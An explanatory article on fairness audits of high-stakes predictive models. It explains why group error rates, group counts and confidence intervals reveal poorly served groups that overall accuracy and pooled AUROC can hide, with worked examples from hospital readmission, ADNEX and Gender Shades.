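# Fairness audits of high-stakes predictive models: group error rates and confidence intervals alongside overall accuracy

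## Error rates, groups and sampling error

A fairness audit of a predictive model checks whether the model makes more mistakes, or more harmful ones, about some groups than about others. Such models help hospitals choose patients for extra care, welfare agencies choose claims to investigate, and courts decide whom to detain. Evaluations typically report one figure for everybody, such as overall accuracy, the share of people the model classified correctly. A model can have a good overall figure and still perform very poorly for a small group. Some researchers therefore want evaluators of high-stakes models to publish each group's error rates alongside the overall figure, with a confidence interval for each rate and the number of people it is based on. The case for doing so depends on what the rates measure and how precisely a test can estimate them.

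### A risk model and its confusion table

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example of a hospital that wants to offer follow-up care to patients likely to return within 30 days of discharge. A risk model is a formula, fitted to the records of past patients, that converts facts about a new patient (age, diagnoses, test results) into a score, often an estimated probability. The hospital sets a decision threshold and offers the extra care to the patients the model flags, meaning those who score at or above the threshold. To find out how well this works, an evaluator applies the model to a test set, which contains records of patients whose outcomes are known and that the developer did not use to fit the model.

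Suppose the test set holds 1,000 patients, of whom 100 came back. Setting the flags against the outcomes gives a confusion table.

| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model classified 60 + 720 = 780 patients correctly, an accuracy of 78%. Its false negative rate (FNR), the share of readmitted patients it failed to flag, is 40/100, or 40%. Medical papers often give the complement, sensitivity, which is 60% here. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of patients not readmitted whom it flagged, is 180/900, or 20%. Its complement, specificity, is 80%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who were readmitted, is 60/240, or 25%. The base rate, the share of all patients who were readmitted, is 10%.

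Accuracy counts the 40 missed patients and the 180 false alarms as 220 equal mistakes. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that accuracy is also easy to inflate when the outcome is rare. A rule that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate on this test set, twelve percentage points better than the model, with a false negative rate of 100%.

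Some measures use the scores directly and need no threshold. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted 20% risk of returning will return. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant before surgery is done. In data on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91, yet 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied.

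### Who bears which error

The same ADNEX data show why one kind of error can matter far more than another to the person concerned. With the threshold at a 10% probability of cancer, a common recommendation, the model flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours. Accuracy was 79%, the false negative rate about 5% and the false positive rate about 36%. This imbalance is deliberate, because a miss can mean that a woman with cancer gets a conservative operation, which is usually a graver harm than the unnecessarily extensive surgery that can follow a false alarm. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one performed on a woman with a malignant tumour.

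In policing, false positives often do more harm to the person judged than false negatives. Face recognition software compares a photograph of a suspect with stored photographs and returns likely matches, and a false match can lead police to jail an innocent person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after such a match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his suit against the detective go ahead in November 2026, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent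 years. These cases show how much harm a false match can do, but not how often false matches happen or to whom, because nobody has counted the innocent people whom the software correctly passed over.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) observe in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that those who run a surveillance system may value a low false negative rate, while those under surveillance may value a low false positive rate. Reporting only one of these rates in an audit in effect favors one group's priorities over the other's.

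### Sampling error and confidence intervals

The 40% in the hospital's table describes 100 particular patients, but the hospital wants to know about future patients. If it drew many test sets at random from a very large population in which the model misses exactly 40% of those who come back, the measured rate would vary because each set would contain different patients. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. With 100 readmitted patients in each test set, about 97 in every 100 sets would give a rate between 30% and 50%. With only 10 in each, roughly one set in six would give 20% or less, and another one in six would give 60% or more. Two groups that the model serves equally well can therefore look very different in the same audit.

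A 95% confidence interval puts a range around the measured rate to allow for sampling error. Wilson's formula, a common choice for proportions, gives 31% to 50% for 40 missed patients out of 100, and 17% to 69% for 4 missed out of 10. The 95% is the method's coverage. If evaluators drew many test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, provided that the method's assumptions, such as random sampling, held.

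*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the common misreadings of a confidence interval. The interval from 31% to 50% either contains the true rate or does not, so it is wrong to say that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside it. It is also wrong to expect 95% of future audits to produce estimates inside it, because even under ideal conditions a repeat study of the same precision has only about an 83% chance of doing so.

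The misreading that matters most for comparing groups is to treat overlapping confidence intervals as evidence that the groups do not differ. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though a direct test of the difference gives a P value of 0.03, below the customary cut-off of 0.05. A P value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference and every other assumption held. Auditors can avoid this error by computing a confidence interval for the difference between the groups.

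These misreadings are common among professionals too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group, including statisticians. In one Dutch survey, only about 2% of students and researchers rejected all six faulty statements about an interval, though other researchers have criticised the questionnaire. Even so, the review gives a reason to publish intervals. Among Australian university students who saw a non-significant result, 39% took it to mean "no effect" when it was presented as a significance test, compared with 13% when it was presented as a confidence interval. This error is dangerous in audits because the gap for a small group will often be non-significant even when the model performs badly for that group.

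### Who audits, and what they call it

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as an evaluation of performance against expected behaviour, within a broader process of accountability. In a first-party audit, a developer checks its own product. In a second-party audit, the buyer checks it, as when a public body tests a system for bias before purchase. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body checks it, as when the US Food and Drug Administration examines a medical AI tool before it reaches the market. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) instead applies "second-party" to contractors working for the developer, so readers cannot tell from the label alone who paid the auditor.

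Journalists and academics fit none of these categories, and Raji and colleagues note that work by these groups is not conventionally considered auditing. Yet outsiders have produced many of the best-known findings, including the newsroom ProPublica's examination of COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. It makes more sense to use "fairness audit" broadly and then ask in each case what access the auditor had and what stake they had in the result. Developers know how their systems work but may prefer to keep bad results private, while outsiders can usually only supply inputs and observe outputs.

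Official testers can miss differences in error rates between groups if they don't check for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested commercial face recognition for decades but published only aggregate error rates. Raji and colleagues recount that when it broke the results down by race, sex, age and country of birth in 2019, it found Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

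Breaking results down in this way is called disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines it as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues had already listed the term among their keywords in 2018, although Herlihy and colleagues credit Barocas, Guo and colleagues with introducing it. The practice is older than the term. Since 1998, the Food and Drug Administration has required drug companies to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender. The 2021 paper added an account of the choices involved. It illustrates the basic problem with a test set of 90 people from one group and 10 from another, on which a system can be 90% accurate while being wrong about everyone in the smaller group.

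Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination with agreed roles that also covers procedures and documents. A disaggregated evaluation would be one part of such an examination. They also distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which state a hypothesis in advance and account for other factors that could produce a gap, from exploratory ones, which do not aim for conclusive evidence. They consider most of the famous studies exploratory.

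### What the proposal asks for

A group error rate is an error rate computed on the members of one group. For example, the false negative rate for patients over 80 is the share of readmitted over-80s whom the model missed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting these rates, with confidence intervals when possible, in a "model card", a one- or two-page document that accompanies a released model. They also recommend reporting rates for intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes. Error rates are more useful to report than success rates, because readers barely notice the difference between 99% and 98%, although the lower rate means twice as many people harmed.

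Group counts belong in the report because combining attributes quickly produces small groups. In Herlihy and colleagues' test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity have fewer than 25 members. The false negative rate is calculated from even fewer people, since its denominator includes only readmitted patients, and it is undefined for a group with none. Evaluators commonly drop such groups or merge them into "other". Reporting the count at least shows readers how little is known about them.

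Van Calster and colleagues would put AUROC, a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness ahead of error rates. They argue that, at most thresholds doctors would choose, a model with correct probabilities can score worse on accuracy and similar measures than a model with wrong ones. When they corrected ADNEX's probabilities to fit the data better, sensitivity improved but specificity and PPV fell. This is a strong argument against choosing a model by its accuracy, but a weaker one against publishing group error rates alongside calibration, because decisions made at the threshold in use affect patients, and the two error rates at least show misses and false alarms separately.

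Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness, because even the best possible model will usually perform differently when the groups themselves differ. Suppose every patient has a true risk of returning to the hospital of either 50% or 10%, and the model predicts each patient's risk correctly and flags those above 30%. In a group of 100 split evenly between the two risks, 30 patients return on average and the model misses 5 of them, a false negative rate of 17%. In another group of 100, only 10 patients have the higher risk, so on average 14 return and the model misses 9, a rate of 64%. A gap in error rates therefore does not prove that a model is defective, and forcing the rates to match could make its predictions worse.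 But the hospital would still need the second group's own error rate to know that 9 of its 14 returning patients went home without follow-up care.

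## Calculation: how a good overall figure can hide a badly served group

A model's overall accuracy limits how badly it can perform for any one group. This limit can be informative for a large group, but the overall figure is often consistent with the model being wrong about every member of a small one.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 patients and the model classifies 9,400 of them correctly, an accuracy of 94%. One group has 500 members, and the model is right about 350 of them, or 70%. It must then be right about 9,050 of the other 9,500 patients, or 95.3%. The overall figure is the average of the two group accuracies, each weighted by the group's share of the test set:

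0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 95.3% = 94%

The same holds for any number of groups, provided that every patient belongs to exactly one.

The overall error rate limits how high a group's error rate can be. Let E be the overall error rate, w the group's share of the test set, e the group's error rate and r the error rate for everyone else. Then E = w × e + (1 − w) × r. Since r cannot be negative, e cannot exceed E/w. With an overall error rate of 6%, a group that makes up 20% of the test set can have an error rate of at most 30%, and a group that makes up 10% can have an error rate of at most 60%. For the group of 500 in a test set of 10,000, the formula gives 120%, so any error rate is possible. The model could be wrong about all 500 and still be 94% accurate overall if it made only 100 mistakes about the other 9,500. Overall accuracy cannot rule out complete failure for a group whose share of the test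 set is smaller than the overall error rate.

A confidence interval around the overall figure does not reveal the badly served group. Wilson's formula gives 93.5% to 94.4% for 9,400 correct predictions out of 10,000, which is a precise estimate of the average only. The group's own interval is 66% to 74%.

The averaging also affects which model a developer chooses. Raising accuracy for the group of 500 from 70% to 95.3% would correct about 126 mistakes and lift overall accuracy to 95.3%, but correcting 126 mistakes among the other 9,500 patients would lift it by the same amount. A developer who compares versions by overall accuracy alone therefore has no reason to prefer the first improvement.

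Overall error rates are also weighted averages, but the false negative rate weights each group by its share of the people who have the outcome, and the false positive rate weights each group by its share of the people who do not. In the two groups of 100 patients from Pfohl and colleagues' argument, the model missed 5 of 30 returning patients (17%) in the first group and 9 of 14 (64%) in the second, so the overall false negative rate is 14 out of 44, or 32%. This is closer to the first group's rate because that group has 30 of the 44 returning patients, although the groups are equally large.

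The ceiling of E/w holds because error rates cannot be negative. If a measure can be positive or negative, a gain in one group can cancel a loss in another. Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend as a measure of clinical usefulness, is true positives per person minus false positives per person, with the false positives given a weight set by the decision threshold. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) shows that, when all groups share a threshold, a model's overall gain in net benefit is the average of the group gains, weighted by group size. In its case study, which assumes equal numbers of men and women, the gain was 0.00345 for women and −0.00160 for men. The average is about 0.0009, so the model looks better overall even though men would do better without it. The overall conclusion would be wrong only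 if treating a man who needed it did more than 2.156 times as much good as treating a woman who needed it. The paper's evidence-based estimate of that ratio is 1.867.

Calibration errors in different groups can also cancel out. If two equally large groups have true rates of 15% and 5%, a model that predicts an average risk of 10% for each group will match the overall rate while underestimating the first group's risk and overestimating the second's.

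### Two kinds of mistake in one figure

Accuracy also combines false positives and false negatives into one figure. In the hospital example, a rule that flagged nobody was more accurate than the model, and such a rule becomes more accurate as the outcome becomes rarer. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, tested a heart-disease risk model on 166,088 American patients, of whom 2,934, or 1.8%, later developed the disease. A rule that flagged none of these patients would have been about 98% accurate.

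Publishing accuracy for each group does not solve this problem, because a group's accuracy depends on its base rate:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

If a model has a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 20% in every group, its accuracy is 78% in a group with a base rate of 10% and 70% in a group with a base rate of 50%. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would report an eight-point gap between the two groups, even though their false negative and false positive rates are the same.

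Two groups can also have the same accuracy but very different error rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, including 100 cases, and the model makes 60 mistakes in each. Accuracy is 94% in both. If the first group's mistakes are 50 misses and 10 false alarms, and the second group's are 10 misses and 50 false alarms, the false negative rates are 50% and 10%. That difference matters most to a hospital deciding who gets follow-up care. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, argue that audits of readmission models should give priority to the false negative rate, because when a model under-flags a disadvantaged group, its members miss out on help meant to narrow the gap, while a false alarm mostly wastes staff time.

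### Why pooled AUROC is different

AUROC avoids the problem of rare outcomes, since a model that gives everyone the same score gets 0.5 however low the base rate. But the pooled AUROC, calculated on the whole test set, is not a weighted average of the group AUROCs, whatever weights are used.

Suppose a model scores two groups of 100 patients each, with base rates of 10% and 50%. It scores every member of the second group above every member of the first, but its scores within each group are no better than guesses. To compute the pooled AUROC, an evaluator pairs each of the 60 patients who have the outcome with each of the 140 who do not, and counts how often the model gave the higher score to the patient with the outcome.

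| Patient with the outcome | Patient without it | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | First group | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| Second group | Second group | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Second group | First group | 50 × 90 = 4,500 | 4,500 |
| First group | Second group | 10 × 50 = 500 | 0 |
| Total | | 8,400 | 6,200 |

The pooled AUROC is 6,200/8,400, or 0.74, even though the AUROC within each group is 0.5. The excess over 0.5 comes from comparisons between the groups, mainly the 4,500 pairs in which the patient with the outcome is in the high-risk group and the patient without it is in the low-risk group.

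A model could get this result by using only a patient's group membership. It would give everyone in the first group a risk of 10% and everyone in the second a risk of 50%. Those probabilities are also perfectly calibrated. If a hospital set its threshold at 30%, it would flag the whole second group and nobody in the first, so the false negative rate would be 100% in the first group and zero in the second. The AUROC would be 0.5 in both groups, because all patients in a group have the same score and evaluators count a tied pair as half correct.

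Pooling can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose the model ranks patients perfectly within each group but places every member of the first group above every member of the second. The AUROC is 1 in both groups, but the pooled AUROC is 3,900/8,400, or 0.46, which is slightly worse than guessing.

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The term is most common in work on treatment effects. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) gives an example in which a treatment changes the risk of an event by −0.078 in one half of a population and by −0.369 in the other. The change for the whole population is −0.224, the average of the two. Odds ratios for subgroups do not average this way. Accuracy and the two error rates are collapsible, with the weights described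 above, but AUROC is not.

AUROC is still an average of the rates of correct ranking in the four rows of the table. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proposes reporting the cross-group rows separately, under the name xAUC. It presents xAUC as a way to reconcile the two sides of the argument over COMPAS, in which the developer cited equal AUROCs within racial groups and ProPublica cited unequal error rates.

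This breakdown gives a much weaker ceiling than the one for accuracy. If a group supplies 5% of the patients with the outcome and 5% of those without it, only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the pairs consist of two patients from that group. The pooled AUROC would have to exceed 0.99875 to rule out that the model was guessing within that group.

The same effect occurs in spatial data. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) treats it as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the parts. Using a point's east–west position to predict where events would cluster gave an AUROC of 0.73 across an artificial map, but 0.47 and 0.50 within its two subregions.

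Wang and colleagues found large differences of this kind in patient records. The heart-disease model had an AUROC of 0.676 among patients with public insurance, compared with 0.825 across all pairs that included at least one such patient. Age is a plausible reason. Americans over 65 mostly have public insurance, and the model gives older people higher scores, so many cross-group comparisons are easy. A doctor choosing among publicly insured patients would have to rely on the ranking with the lower AUROC.

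Wang and colleagues argue that audits should use the wider set of pairs, because hospitals apply one threshold to everybody. The AUROCs within each group were almost equal, at 0.781 for Hispanic patients and 0.777 for non-Hispanic patients, but the wider measure gave 0.710 and 0.785. Equal group AUROCs therefore do not prove equal service. The wider measure also has a weakness, because the group that scores higher can depend on which version is used. When Wang and colleagues used a version that accounts for when each event happened, the order reversed, with 0.841 for Hispanic patients and 0.775 for the others. Error rates at the threshold doctors use are easier to interpret, because they count the patients whom the model missed or wrongly flagged.

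### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of the averaging problem in commercial products. In April and May 2017, it tested three services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. The task is not itself high-stakes, but police and other agencies use related software to identify suspects.

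Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women (4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark), so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament and their contrasting skin tones. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the study divided into lighter and darker halves. The table shows the share of faces that each service mislabelled, with group sizes calculated from the published percentages.

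| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper labels its accuracy figures "positive predictive value", but they are consistent with plain accuracy. The average of the group error rates, weighted by group size, matches the overall error rate for Microsoft and IBM. For Face++ the average is 9.2%, a little below the published 10.0%.

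The overall figure depends on who is in the test set. If IBM's four group error rates had stayed the same but the test set had matched IJB-A's group proportions, its overall error would have been about 5% instead of 12%. A buyer would have seen an accuracy of about 95%, even though the service was still wrong about one in three darker-skinned women.

Breaking the results down by one attribute at a time would have hidden part of the problem. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but the rate was 0.7% for the men and 34.5% for the women. Any group's error rate can hide a worse-served group within it, including one that no recorded attribute defines. For this reason, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests groups found by algorithm as well as those chosen in advance.

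The paper's tables contain no confidence intervals, but Wilson's formula gives intervals of 29% to 41% for IBM's error rate on darker women and 0.05% to 1.5% for lighter men, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. Differences between the photographs might explain it, since most of the lighter-skinned people were European and the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on only the 437 South African members, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting. Among them, Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that image quality did not fully account for the gap. They did not attribute the gap to skin tone alone, because skin tone may be associated with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

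The South African results also show why error rates need confidence intervals. Microsoft's error rate of zero for lighter-skinned women there is based on only 27 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 12%.

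## Computing an interval for one group and for the gap between two

The interval of 0% to 12% for Microsoft's error rate uses all 27 lighter-skinned South African women, because the service gave each of them a label that was either right or wrong. A false negative rate usually uses far fewer people, because only those with the outcome count. If a group has 200 patients and a base rate of 10%, the sample size is 20 for its false negative rate and 180 for its false positive rate. The sample size for its PPV is the number of patients flagged.

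Entering too large a sample size makes an interval look more precise than it is. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of software that sorts 2,000 texts, of which 300 are positive. If it finds 264 of the 300, its sensitivity is 88% and the Wilson interval runs from 83.8% to 91.2%. An auditor who entered 2,000 as the sample size instead of 300 would get an interval of 86.5% to 89.4%, which is less than half as wide.

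*Fairness Theatre* (2026), which tests bias corrections for an early warning system controlled by its vendor, shows how imprecise an error rate can be for a small group. The test set included 42 people of unknown gender, and the published rates imply that 18 of them were positives. The model missed a third of those 18, and the interval for that miss rate runs from 12% to 56%.

### Four intervals for one error rate

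Let n be the number of positives in the group, x the number the model missed, and p = x/n the measured false negative rate. Most introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how far a measured rate typically falls from the true one. The multiplier is 1.96 because about 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For 2 missed cases out of 20, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/20), or 0.067, so the interval is 10% plus or minus 13 points, or −3% to 23%, even though an error rate can't be negative. For 0 missed out of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, but 20 patients are too few to show that the model never misses anyone.

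Wilson's interval avoids both problems by computing the standard error from each candidate for the true rate, where Wald's uses the measured rate. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate. Solving for the limits gives:

(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(n × p(1 − p) + 0.96)

For 2 out of 20, the centre is 3.92/23.84, or 16.4%, and the half-width is 13.7 points, so the interval runs from about 3% to 30%. The centre is higher than the observed 10% because the formula in effect adds nearly two misses and nearly two correct flags to the data.

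The Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. For 0 wrong flags out of 20, its upper limit is the true error rate at which all 20 flags would be correct with a probability of 2.5%. Solving (1 − rate)²⁰ = 0.025 gives about 17%.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. The auditor starts with a prior distribution, which describes what they believe before seeing the data and here counts as half a miss and half a correct flag. They then add the observed counts and take the middle 95% of the resulting distribution as the interval. When there are no misses, they set the lower limit to zero.

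| Method | 2 missed of 20 | 0 missed of 20 | Coverage if the true rate is 10% and n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −3.1% to 23.1% | 0% to 0% | 87.6% |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 30.1% | 0% to 16.1% | 95.7% |
| Jeffreys | 2.1% to 28.4% | 0% to 11.7% | 95.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.2% to 31.7% | 0% to 16.8% | 98.9% |

The last column is the sum of the binomial probabilities of every result whose interval contains 10%. Wald's coverage is low mainly because about 12% of such test sets contain no missed case, and each of these gives a zero-width interval.

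Larger samples do not reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 100 observations, coverage is 95.2% when the true rate is 10.6% and 91.1% when it is 10.7%. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 observations, then drops to 79.2% at 592. Coverage jumps because the number of misses is a whole number, so a tiny change in the rate or the sample size can mean that one more possible count produces an interval that excludes the true rate.

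Anglin simulated samples of 10 to 250 with true rates of 50% to 95%, the range in which sensitivities usually fall. With fewer than 50 positives and a high sensitivity, the Wald interval often covered the true value less than 90% of the time, and in some cases 60% or less. Coverage stayed close to or above 95% for the Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull intervals, the last of which is a simplified version of Wilson.

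Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, where these two and Agresti-Coull are very similar, they recommend Agresti-Coull because it is the easiest to compute. They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its intervals are wide and their coverage is often well above 95%. Wilson is a sensible default for an audit at any count, but Clopper-Pearson is safer when misses are very rare, because Wilson's coverage can fall to about 84% when the true rate is close to zero. Jeffreys can also have low coverage when the model missed nobody. Brown and colleagues' modified version uses the Clopper-Pearson upper limit in that case, which raises the limit from 11.7% to 16.8% for 0 misses out of 20.

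### The gap between two groups

Suppose a model misses 30 of 100 positives in one group and 17 of 100 in another. The Wilson intervals for the two miss rates are 21.9% to 39.6% and 10.9% to 25.5%. They overlap, but as Greenland and colleagues' example showed, overlap does not rule out a real difference.

The statistician Robert Newcombe's method builds an interval for the gap out of the two Wilson intervals. If the groups have measured rates p₁ and p₂, lower limits l₁ and l₂, and upper limits u₁ and u₂, then:

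lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

In the example, the first rate is 8.1 points above its lower limit and the second is 8.5 points below its upper limit. The square root of 8.1² + 8.5² is 11.8, so the lower limit for the gap is 13 − 11.8, or 1.2 points. The upper limit is 24.4 points. The interval for the gap excludes zero even though the two groups' separate intervals overlap.

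Checking whether the intervals overlap means adding the two distances, which gives 16.6 points, more than the gap itself. Adding them would be right only if sampling error had pushed one group's rate up and the other's down, each by the full distance. Because the groups contain different people, their errors are independent, and two such errors together are much rarer than either one alone. Two 95% intervals that do not overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference.

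According to NCSS's software manual *Two Proportions*, Newcombe compared eleven methods in 1998 and recommended the Wilson-based one. Statistical notes by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, report that he found the Wald interval for a difference to be biased when the true difference is near zero, as it is when the audited model is fair. Auditors should check which interval their software computes. The R package cardx, for example, offers only the Wald interval for a difference, according to PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*.

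A ratio can be more informative than a difference when both rates are low. Miss rates of 1% and 3% differ by only two points, but people in the second group are three times as likely to be missed. The usual interval for a ratio, named after Katz, works on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is:

√(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

For 30 and 17 misses out of 100 in each group, the ratio is 1.76 and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.27. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the log scale and converting back gives a 95% interval of 1.04 to 2.99. The formula divides by each group's number of misses, so it can't be used when either group has none. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, warn that neither this Katz interval nor the Wald interval for a difference performs well unless the samples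 are large.

These formulas assume that nobody belongs to both groups. Comparing women over 80 with the whole test set breaks this assumption because the test set includes them, so an auditor should compare them with everyone else. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use a narrower comparison group in *meval*, a free software toolbox for auditing medical imaging models. They compare women under 25 with people who are neither women nor under 25, which leaves out young men and older women. This limits the number of tests, but the result can differ from a comparison with everyone else, so auditors should state which comparison group they used.

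### AUROC and the bootstrap

Each patient appears in many of the pairs that AUROC is based on, so AUROC can't be treated as a simple proportion. The standard method for computing its interval, named after the statistician Elizabeth DeLong, accounts for this. It calculates, for each positive case, the share of negative cases that the model scored lower and, for each negative case, the share of positive cases that the model scored higher. The squared standard error of the AUROC is the variance of the first set of shares divided by the number of positives, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of negatives. If a group has few positives, the first term stays large however many negatives there are.

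DeLong's method has the same flaw as Wald's. If the model ranks every positive above every negative, all the shares equal 1, both variances are zero and the interval has zero width. Sutariya and Petersen therefore switch to another of Newcombe's methods when a group has 50 or fewer members or an AUROC of 1.

The bootstrap is an alternative that works for almost any measure. The auditor draws a sample of the same size from the test set, putting each record back after drawing it, so a record can appear several times or not at all. The auditor repeats this thousands of times, computes the measure on each sample, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results, called the percentile interval. In a small group, some samples may contain no positive cases, leaving AUROC undefined. A stratified bootstrap prevents this by drawing positives and negatives separately.

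Stratifying does not help when there are few errors to draw from. If the model missed 0 of 20 positives, every new sample also contains no misses, and the interval again has zero width. If it missed 2 of 20, about 12% of the samples contain no misses, so the percentile interval runs from 0% to 25% even though the model missed two people. The same thing happened in *Fairness Theatre*, whose stratified bootstrap gave a false positive rate of 0% to 27% for the unknown-gender group. The published rate implies 3 false positives among 24 negatives, for which Wilson's interval is 4% to 31%.

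Two recent comparisons agree with this arithmetic. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), Wilson's interval for accuracy had better coverage than three kinds of bootstrap at all nine sample sizes tested, although the difference was small with 50 or more cases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that bootstrap intervals for small groups tended to be off-centre and too narrow. It uses Bayesian intervals whenever any count in the table is below ten.

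For measures with no convenient formula, Anglin proposes adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. In the simulations, this brought coverage to 95% or above for every rate and sample size shown, while the ordinary percentile interval's coverage rarely reached that level when the true rate was 95%.

An interval for AUROC also does not replace one for the error rates. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to read chest X-rays. Its AUROC for recognising X-rays with no finding did not differ significantly between racial groups, but its specificity did, because one shared threshold produced a different balance of errors in each group.

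### Several records from one person

A patient who leaves hospital five times in a year contributes five records to a readmission test set. If the model is wrong about this patient once, it will probably be wrong again, so the five records contain less information than records from five different patients. All the formulas above treat records as independent, so the intervals they give are too narrow.

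The design effect measures the loss. If each person supplies B records and the correlation between records from the same person is ρ, it is approximately:

1 + ρ × (B − 1)

The effective sample size is the number of records divided by the design effect. Suppose 20 people supply 30 positive records each, with a correlation of 0.1 between records from the same person. The design effect is 3.9, so the 600 records carry about as much information as 154 independent ones, and the interval should be about twice as wide as the one from the ordinary formula. An auditor can use the effective sample size in Wilson's formula. With few people, the interval needs a further correction because the correlation is itself uncertain.

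The bootstrap can instead resample people. A cluster bootstrap draws people at random and keeps all of their records. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the records within each person. Anglin tested both on simulated data in which a classifier was right 90% of the time on average but was more accurate for some people than for others. With 20 people and about 30 records each, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical bootstrap's 94.7%, both with artificial observations added. With about three records each, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was already close to 95%, and the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were wider than necessary. Resampling individual records gave about 92% coverage even with this few records per person.

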